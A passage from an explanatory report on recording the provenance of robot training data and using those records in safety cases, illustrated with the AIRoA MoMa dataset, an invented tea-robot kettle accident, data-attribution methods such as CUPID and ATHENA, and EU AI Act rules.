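The training record should include the order of the stages as well as the names of the datasets. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) compares three training routes that used the same robot mixture and the same LIBERO demonstrations in different stages, so a list of datasets would be identical for all three. They scored 55.6%, 59.7% and 63.9% on LIBERO-Plus, the test with altered cameras and other changes. The highest-scoring route had an additional training stage, which may explain part of its lead.

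### AIRoA MoMa, a fleet of 56 robots

*AIRoA MoMa* (Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger pipeline. Operators at eight sites recorded more than 80,000 hours of demonstrations using 56 Toyota robots, each with an arm on a mobile base.

Operators follow a fixed series of steps for each task, such as moving to a shelf and then grasping a bottle. During the session, the collection system records when each step begins and ends and whether it succeeded, so nobody has to reconstruct this from video. Each step also gets an instruction, a site, a robot identifier, its place in the series and an identifier for the whole attempt. The listed fields do not include an operator identifier, although dashboards track operators' performance.

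The software converts each uploaded batch into a separate dataset with a version tag, and a training set can combine any of these datasets. If someone finds a bug in the converter, the team should be able to rebuild only the affected datasets under new tags.

Takanami and colleagues align all the streams to 10 steps a second, but add a "freshness indicator" showing whether each value is new or repeated. They also keep the last 100 force readings at every step, so short impacts aren't lost. In 4,608 episodes, however, the recording had only one force reading per step, and the converter repeated it to fill all 100 places. Because they disclose this, readers won't mistake the repeated values for a constant force.

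Filtering had a larger effect. In the internal training collection, 62.4% of attempts still have every step of their task. In the public release, which is more strictly filtered, only 2.6% do. The filters judge each step separately, so one rejected step makes an attempt incomplete. If every step has a 70% chance of being kept, a ten-step attempt has a $0.7^{10}$ chance, or about 3%, of staying complete. The shared identifier lets a reader see that a step is missing, but not whether it was removed because the robot dropped something or because it took too long.

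The public release has 5,025 hours and includes only successful steps. The failures stay in the internal pool of raw recordings, so the team could still study or release them.

A list of training episodes also doesn't show how often training used each one. Takanami and colleagues trained a VLA for 250,000 updates of 2,048 examples each, or 512 million examples in total. They weighted all 75 tasks equally, so each task supplied about 6.8 million examples. The largest task, picking up items that have fallen over inside a shelf, has 2,222 hours of data, or 80 million frames, while the dishwasher task has 45 hours, or 1.6 million frames. If the program picked frames at random within each task, it used a typical dishwasher frame about four times and about one shelf frame in twelve. An engineer assessing the effect of faulty dishwasher data would need to know how the tasks were weighted.

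### Hashes, signatures and spot checks

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one pixel of one frame changes the string. *RoboLineage* describes storing hashes of its records, including the frozen list of episodes behind each training run, so a later user can check that nobody has replaced a file. However, someone who alters a file can also replace its hash if both are in the same folder. Digitally signing the hash prevents this, because anyone can verify the signature but only the holder of a secret key can make a new one.

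A signature cannot show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If operator 3 uses arm A but selects arm B, the software will sign "arm B". The signature will remain valid and may make the error more convincing. Signatures also can't show that a dataset is complete, because a laboratory could delete its failed attempts before signing the rest. Numbering every attempt when it starts would help, since deleting attempt 113 would leave a gap between 112 and 114. RoboFACTS keeps a similar log, which includes attempts that the gate refused.

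The Kelo engineers' experience suggests that automatic capture is the best protection against missing entries. But if someone copies a settings file from one arm to another, the software will record the wrong arm in every episode. Such errors are at least consistent, and checking the records against something independent, such as a photo of the arm's serial plate, should expose them.

People also have to compare some records with what happened. If 2% of episodes have a wrong label, a random check of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one of them:

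$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 0.98$$

If only 0.1% of the records are wrong, the chance falls to 18%. Errors often cluster in one session or with one operator, so the sample should cover many sessions and operators.

Comparing simple counts can also reveal problems. For *Autonomous mobile robot operations logistics* (2026), a dataset from a robot doing transport jobs, researchers compared the number of records in each shift. One evening had far fewer than the others, and they traced this to a bug in the program that generated the jobs. They also released the raw robot-state tables alongside the cleaned ones, which lets users apply their own filters.

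Of these protections, only raw recordings can restore lost information. A hash can show that a converted file has changed, and a spot check can reveal a wrong label, but correcting either usually requires the original recording. A laboratory that can adopt only two of these measures should probably choose automatic capture and raw recordings.

### Storage, labour and confidentiality

Lineage records take up little space. In tests of *RoboLineage*, a raw recording averaged 72.6 MiB and its lineage records 68 KiB, or 0.09% as much. At those sizes, the expanded mug laboratory's 18,400 attempts would need about 1.3 TiB for recordings and 1.2 GiB for lineage. Keeping the 3,400 attempts that the laboratory aborted or discarded would take about 240 GiB, which fits on a cheap drive. Storage is a more serious cost for a fleet with 80,000 hours of video. Such a fleet could keep every near miss, failure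 and takeover in full, and a random sample of the ordinary attempts.

Labour is usually the greater cost. The RoboFACTS gate took a median of 12.7 seconds in the simulated fault tests. That hardly matters before a long flight, but it would nearly double the time for a 15-second mug episode. The laboratory could run every check at the start of a session and only the quickest ones before each attempt. This would save time but could miss a camera that someone knocks during the session.

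*RoboLineage* reports that, for every 30 attempts, software cut the time spent on work other than collection from 89.7 minutes to 13.7, at a cost of $11.60 for calls to AI models. Most of the saving came from having models review the videos and prepare the data. The timings exclude the initial work of connecting the software to a robot and a training program. Before operators made any corrections, the system wrongly accepted about four (2.1%) of the 194 attempts that experts had rejected.

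Using an outside company's models means sending it images from the laboratory or from someone's home. A model running on local computers avoids this, but the one tested for *RoboLineage* made the right decision about whether and how to use an attempt in 83.5% of cases, compared with 96.4% for the full system with a hosted model. The local model was tested on a smaller set of attempts and sent about a quarter of them to a person for review, so keeping the images private takes more labour.

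Raw recordings create the greatest confidentiality problem because they contain everything that a public release removes. Takanami and colleagues dropped no episodes for privacy reasons. They blurred the 8.6% of released videos in which software detected a person with enough confidence, but this doesn't protect people in the raw files.

A laboratory can publish the hash of a raw recording while keeping the recording private. An investigator who later receives the file can confirm that it hasn't changed since the hash was published. This works well for video, but a hash can reveal a short entry such as an operator's name, because anyone with a staff list could hash each name and look for a match. The laboratory can prevent this by adding a long random string to the name before hashing it and keeping the string secret. If the laboratory deletes a raw recording to protect the people in it, investigators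 will have no file to check against the hash.

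## Using provenance in a safety assessment

A provenance record becomes safety evidence when someone uses it to support or challenge a specific claim about a robot. Engineers usually set out such claims in a safety case, where they argue for each claim and attach evidence to each step of the argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition, in which the case must show that a system is safe for a particular application and operating environment. Evidence from an empty test kitchen may therefore do little to show that a robot is safe in a busy café.

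Consider an invented tea-making robot for offices and cafés. It has one arm, two cameras and a VLA that learned from teleoperated demonstrations. Part of its safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The arm cannot crush a hand | A separate controller stops the arm at 20 newtons, whatever the policy commands | Force tests on a dummy hand |
| The arm keeps hot kettles away from hands | The policy learned to wait when a hand is near | Behaviour tests, training-data records |
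| The tests represent real kitchens | Test conditions match those at customers' sites | Reference domain, gap list, site surveys |

Training-data records provide no evidence for the first claim, because the force controller works the same way whatever the policy has learned. Hawkins and colleagues say that safeguards without machine learning can reduce how much a developer has to prove about the learned part, so it makes sense to use them wherever possible. But a just-boiled kettle can burn skin at a force far below the limit, so the second claim depends on what the policy does when a hand is near.

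### What AMLAS asks of training data

AMLAS is guidance from the University of York for building the machine-learning part of a safety case. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole system and work out what the learned component must do, for example "keep the kettle at least 30 cm from any hand". From that they derive requirements for the data, which have to cover four properties:

| Property | Meaning | Example for the tea robot | Records that help to check it |
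|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the intended setting | Same arm and camera height as the product | Embodiment and sensing entries |
| Completeness | The data cover the ways the setting can vary | Hands near the kettle in every kind of lighting | Reference domain and counts |
| Accuracy | Labels and measurements are correct | Hand distances correct to within 3 cm | Calibration, clocks, who labelled |
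| Balance | Important cases are common enough | A hand nearby in 10% of kettle episodes | Counts by condition, including discards |

Training data usually can't cover every combination of conditions a system may face. In one AMLAS example, a system has to recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to find the missing combinations and explain why the system is acceptable without them. A gap list can identify what is missing, but the explanation takes an engineer's judgement. So does AMLAS's data generation log, which gives the reasons for decisions about collecting and processing data. For example, a provenance record can show that the demonstrations came from an older gripper, but someone still has to argue that the difference doesn't matter.

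AMLAS also requires a separate set of verification data, which a different team gathers to try to make the model fail. The developers must not see this data, because they could train the model to pass those particular cases without fixing the general weakness. Lineage records can help show that none of the verification episodes reached the training set.

Hawkins and colleagues wrote the guidance mainly for models trained on a fixed, labelled dataset, especially classifiers. A road-sign classifier's mistakes don't change which sign it sees next, but *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that a robot policy's errors can lead it into situations that its demonstrations barely represent. A dataset that satisfies all four requirements is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a robot policy than for a classifier.

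### A dataset standard for cars, but not for robots

Carmakers have a more formal document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It applies to AI in safety-related systems of series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. According to ISO's summary of the draft, it covers data quality and completeness, testing, and the evidence for an overall safety argument.

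*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) follows the specification through a dataset's life cycle, from collection and annotation to curation and maintenance. It analyses shortcomings in a dataset as possible causes of hazards. AMLAS has a clearer list of properties to check, but this approach gives more attention to what happens to the data after release. For the tea robot, the data gap "no hands near a hot kettle" would go into the hazard analysis alongside a worn brake or a loose cable.

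Both frameworks mostly use perception as their example, and BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) does the same with an object detector. Object detection involves no actions or human takeovers, so a robot maker who borrows these methods also has to record the control source, interventions and the meaning of each action.

Learned robot behaviour doesn't seem to have an equivalent safety specification. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, relies on measures such as protective stops, speed and force limits, and separation from people. The draft ISO 26264-1 covers humanoid datasets but not the safety of the robots trained on them.

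### Comparing the site with the data, and choosing tests

Before a café installs the robot, the maker can compare the site with the training data:

| Condition at the café | In the training data | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Full 1.7-litre kettle | 1,400 episodes | Ordinary tests |
| Hand within 30 cm of the kettle | No episodes | Test first; keep people out of reach until it passes |
| Steam in front of the camera | Unknown, because nobody labelled steam | Check a sample of videos, then test |
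| Gas burner | Deliberately excluded | Do not install the robot there |

This comparison alone shouldn't determine whether the robot is judged safe. The policy may respond correctly to a hand near a kettle without any training examples of one, or fail with a full kettle despite 1,400 examples. The comparison mainly helps the maker decide which situations to test when the number of tests is limited.

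Suppose the maker can run 600 tests and the café has 24 combinations of conditions. Spreading the tests evenly gives 25 for each combination. If none of the 25 has a bad outcome, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of bad outcomes for that combination at about 12%. Using 300 tests on the combination with a hand near the kettle would lower its limit to 1%, but the other 23 combinations would get about 13 tests each, and their limits would exceed 20%. The severity of a burn probably justifies this uneven split. Some tests should still use randomly chosen conditions, because a gap list can't include factors that nobody has thought of.

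### Finding every model trained on a defective batch

Suppose the maker learns that 300 kettle episodes came from a session with a loose gripper mount. A search of the lineage graph finds three policies trained on those episodes. The search also has to find policies fine-tuned from those three, which could be affected even if their own fine-tuning data is clean, and policies that learned from new episodes collected by an affected policy.

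The maker could start by testing the affected policies that are in use near people. If the records name the dataset but not its version or episode list, the maker has to treat every model trained on any version as suspect.

### An invented accident with a kettle

In this invented example, the tea robot in a café lifts a full kettle and turns towards a cup. Someone reaches for the sugar, and the robot presses the hot kettle against the back of their hand with a force of 12 newtons for 1.5 seconds. The force controller doesn't react because its limit is 20 newtons.

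An investigator would first check the robot's run-time recorder, such as the "ethical black box" that Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed, to see what happened and whether a remote operator was in control. But the recorder couldn't show what the policy had learned from, so the investigator would also need the training provenance records. The investigator can connect the two only if the recorder stores the exact policy version and the serial numbers of the arm and cameras.

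Suppose the recorder shows that policy 14 was in control throughout, and that the hand was visible for two seconds before contact. There are at least four things that might have gone wrong earlier:

| Explanation | Records to check | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition: nobody recorded hands near a kettle | Collection plans, attempts started, raw recordings | Vary the position of a dummy hand |
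| Miscalibrated camera: its recorded position was wrong | Calibration values and dates, for the training sessions and for this robot | Recalibrate this robot and repeat; retrain without the faulty sessions |
| Hidden takeover: people steered the kettle away in tests that counted as the policy's successes | Control source at every step of the release tests | Repeat those tests with a dummy hand and no takeovers |
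| Removed near miss: inspectors deleted episodes with hands near the kettle | Attempt numbers, discard reasons, raw recordings | Retrain with suitable episodes restored |

The released training set has 1,900 kettle episodes, none with a hand within 30 cm. That fits the first and fourth explanations equally well. The attempt log has 2,060 entries, so 160 attempts are missing from the dataset. According to the discard log, 70 had sensor faults and 90 had "abnormal trajectories". In the raw recordings, 34 of those 90 show a hand near the kettle, so the condition did occur during collection and the inspectors removed those episodes. The operator waited in 23 of the 34, and in the other 11 the kettle passed within 5 cm of the hand.

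The other records show two more problems. In 240 of the kettle episodes, the camera was 3 degrees out of position, while the café robot's camera is correctly positioned. Before release, the company counted 50 successful tests with a hand near the kettle, but an operator had taken over in 18 of them.

The records now support three explanations, and the investigator needs experiments to find out which ones mattered. An easy first step is to give policy 14 the images from the accident again, then the same images with the hand edited out. If its commands barely change, the policy probably wasn't responding to the hand, though this test wouldn't show why.

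The next step is to repeat the scene with a cold kettle and a force-sensing dummy hand, and then to retrain the policy in several ways. The 11 near misses shouldn't go back into plain imitation learning, which would copy them, but the 23 episodes in which the operator waited could. The results might be:

| Policy | Contacts with the dummy hand in 60 trials |
|---|---|
| Policy 14 | 27 |
| Retrained with 23 more ordinary kettle episodes | 26 |
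| Retrained without the 240 miscalibrated episodes | 25 |
| Retrained with the 23 waiting episodes restored | 6 |

These results would be good evidence that removing the waiting episodes contributed to the accident and that the camera error mattered little, especially if several training runs of each version gave the same result. The 18 takeovers explain why the company thought the robot was ready. A full investigation would also cover why a robot that carries boiling water had no safeguard except a force limit.

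Looking for the cause at the moment of contact can also be misleading. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes AI agents that revise a robot's policy after failures. On a tool-hanging task, an agent that received feedback once per episode repeatedly attributed the failures to the final reach, and its revised policy succeeded in 7% of new attempts. On a syringe-packing task, where the final state showed what was wrong, the same kind of feedback led to 90% success. In the café, the decisive error could have been a grip or path that the policy chose well before the hand appeared.

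### Tracing behaviour to individual demonstrations

Retraining a policy for every suspected cause is expensive. Data attribution methods estimate the effect of a demonstration without retraining. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, run a policy $m$ times, mark each attempt as a success or failure, and give each training demonstration $\xi$ a score:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \frac{1}{mH}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i \sum_{t}\sum_{k}\psi_{itk}$$

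Here $R_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ succeeded and −1 if it failed, and $H$ is the number of steps. The term $\psi_{itk}$ links step $t$ of the attempt to step $k$ of the demonstration. It estimates how giving more weight to the demonstration step, with observation $s$ and action $a$, would change the log-probability of the action $a'$ that the robot took on seeing $s'$:

$$\psi_{itk} = -\,g^{\top} B^{-1} h, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a'\mid s'), \qquad h = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(s,a)$$

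The two gradients show how changes to the policy's parameters $\theta$ would affect the robot's action and the training error $\ell$, and $B$ describes the curvature of the average training error. A demonstration that made the actions in failed attempts more likely gets a negative score. In the kettle example, the method could identify demonstrations that made the arm more likely to keep moving.

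In one test, a real robot had to put a recycling bin under a receptacle, either by sliding it or by picking it up. Two-thirds of the demonstrations showed sliding. Agia and colleagues then moved the weight inside the bin so that sliding became unreliable, and the policy failed in all 25 attempts. They used CUPID to choose better demonstrations based on these failures, and the new policies succeeded in 84–88% of attempts. In a second test, the policy had learned to associate a white background with pulling a book out horizontally, even with another book on top. Rebalancing the data raised success from 44% to 84%.

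Other methods for selecting data got these cases wrong. Some treated the more varied pick-up demonstrations as low quality, and another attributed the failure to the stacked book instead of the background. An investigator could therefore get a confident but wrong answer from an attribution tool, and should test that answer by retraining.

CUPID has several limits. Scoring a whole dataset takes about as much computing as training the policy, the scores are noisy when there are few attempts, and the method doesn't account for how demonstrations interact. It also can't score an episode that no longer exists. But if the laboratory kept the 23 waiting episodes, CUPID could estimate whether adding them would help, because it can also score new demonstrations.

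*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made the approach practical for VLAs with billions of parameters. It cut the computation for 50 simulated tasks from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26. On six real tasks, a policy trained on the two-thirds of the data that ATHENA selected succeeded in 68.0% of attempts, compared with 60.0% for a policy trained on all the data and 50.0% for one trained on a random two-thirds. With 150 attempts per policy, the lead over the full dataset could be due to chance, but the lead over random selection is less likely to be. ATHENA covers only fine-tuning data and still needs test attempts on the robot.

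*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) starts from a pattern in the internal activity of the policy π0.5 that appears when a grasp fails and the robot recovers. The researchers found the same pattern in about 6.5% of DROID episodes. They then fine-tuned the model again so that it did not learn from those moments, which made up 1.38% of the training tokens.

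To test recovery, the researchers closed the gripper by hand before it reached the object and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. Over 15 trials, the average rose from 3.13 seconds with the original policy to 12.93 with the altered one, compared with 4.34 when they left out random moments instead. The paper's text gives a rise from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds over five trials, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Without this disturbance, the altered policy succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts and the original in 18. Filtering out a tiny part of a dataset can therefore weaken recovery even when the policy succeeds in every ordinary test.

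### What EU law requires, and when

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes close to requiring provenance records for high-risk AI systems. Providers have to address the origin, collection, labelling and cleaning of their data, their assumptions and possible biases, and any relevant data gaps and how to deal with them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. These criteria resemble AMLAS's list. Annex IV requires technical documentation on the provenance, scope and main characteristics of the training data, including how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. Neither the article nor the annex explicitly mentions the control source at each step or the number of discarded attempts.

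However, these provisions no longer apply directly to robots that count as machinery. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has been in force since 27 July 2026. It moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's list of product laws, as EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, explains. For high-risk AI in Section B products, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 generally apply, not Article 10 or the documentation duty.

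The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into machinery law, in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the dates for other systems:

| System | Rules on training data | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in a robot under the Machinery Regulation | Requirements that the Commission has yet to adopt | 2 August 2028 |
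| High-risk AI in a product under a Section A law | Article 10 and Annex IV, unless the Commission limits them | 2 August 2028 |
| Stand-alone high-risk AI, for example in employment | Article 10 and Annex IV | 2 December 2027 |

The tea robot probably falls in the first row, but a surgical robot is a medical device and should fall in the second. A robot sold as a household appliance may come under other product laws.

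The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. AI used only for convenience or performance doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A policy controlling a robot that carries boiling water seems to meet that condition. But a policy is high-risk under this route only if the product also needs assessment by an outside body, so the data requirements won't apply to some robot policies.

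The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, it requires the technical file to describe, where appropriate, the data, development and testing processes. Some machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must also record safety-related decisions at run time and keep the data for a year, but this requirement may not cover a policy whose parameters stay fixed after training.

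Ståhl and Romani (2026) oppose the change in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They say the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's data rules. This is largely right for training data, since describing a process is a much weaker duty than looking for gaps. Supporters of the change wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments, which is a reasonable aim. Whether workers lose protection depends mostly on what the Commission writes by 2028.

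### Testing the robot directly

A sceptical engineer might argue that a safety assessment should rely on testing the robot rather than examining its training data, because people get hurt by what a robot does, and training coverage is a poor guide to that. As described earlier, one simulated policy handled most of the task combinations missing from its training data, while a policy trained on one Franka arm mostly failed on another arm of the same model. Xu and colleagues also found that selecting the demonstrations with the highest quality scores didn't produce the best policies.

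This objection is right that behaviour tests and physical limits should carry the most weight. A safety case with excellent data records and no behaviour tests has almost no evidence that the robot is safe. If a company can't afford both records and tests, it should test the robot and limit what the arm can physically do.

But it is hard to decide what to test, or what a good result means, without knowing about the training data. Suppose the tea robot completes 200 tests without touching a dummy hand. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the rate of contact. If 150 of those tests were in kitchens that also appear in the training data, only 50 show how the robot behaves somewhere new, and for those the limit is 6%. If an operator took over in some of the tests, those tests can't count as the policy's successes. The test results alone don't reveal either problem, so someone has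 to check the records.

The experiment with recovery data shows even more clearly why provenance is useful. The altered policy passed all 20 ordinary tests, and only a test that deliberately disturbed the grasp revealed the problem. An engineer who knew that a new filter had removed recoveries from the training data would have a reason to run that test. After each update, the maker can also use provenance records to choose which tests to repeat first, for example when the kettle data has changed.

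### Records that the robot's maker doesn't have

Even a careful robot maker usually knows little about the images and text used to train its VLA before any robot data. If the café robot ignores a hand, the cause could be in that earlier training. Perhaps few of the images showed hands partly hidden by steam. In that case, a search through the robot episodes would not find the cause. Xu and colleagues warn that influence estimates from fine-tuning may not carry over to pretraining. The maker can still compare the pretrained model's responses to hands with those of the finished policy, but without the earlier data it can only guess why they differ.

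Other evidence exists but belongs to other companies. Chen, Yuan and Li (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, discuss this in *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）*. A manufacturer, a model company, a cloud provider, an integrator and a customer may each know part of how a robot works, and perhaps nobody knows the whole. An accident can involve several of them, for example if a model update changes what the robot recognises and the integrator has removed a safety threshold. For the tea robot, the evidence might be divided like this:

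| Company | Records it could hold |
|---|---|
| Robot maker | Arm and camera serial numbers, calibration, run-time recorder |
| Data supplier | Raw demonstrations, operators, discarded attempts |
| Model company | Pretraining data, training runs, policy versions |
| Cloud provider | Remote access, software updates |
| Integrator | Safety limits, changes made at the site |
| Café | Kitchen layout, lighting, who was present |

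These records are hard to combine if the machines' clocks are not synchronized. Liu and colleagues cite a case in which an 849 ms offset between two machines changed an estimated speed from 6.30 m/s to 2.34 m/s. In the café, the same offset could reverse the apparent order of a remote command and the contact with the hand.

Chen, Yuan and Li recommend agreeing before deployment on who keeps which records, in what format, for how long, and when others may see them. They caution against logging everything, because of privacy and trade secrets. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information the provider needs, with an exception for many free and open-source components, but it doesn't apply directly to machinery either. The tea robot's maker would therefore have to negotiate access itself, preferably before it buys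 the model. If the data supplier deletes its rejected recordings after 90 days and the accident happens on day 100, the 23 episodes in which an operator waited for a hand to move will be gone.
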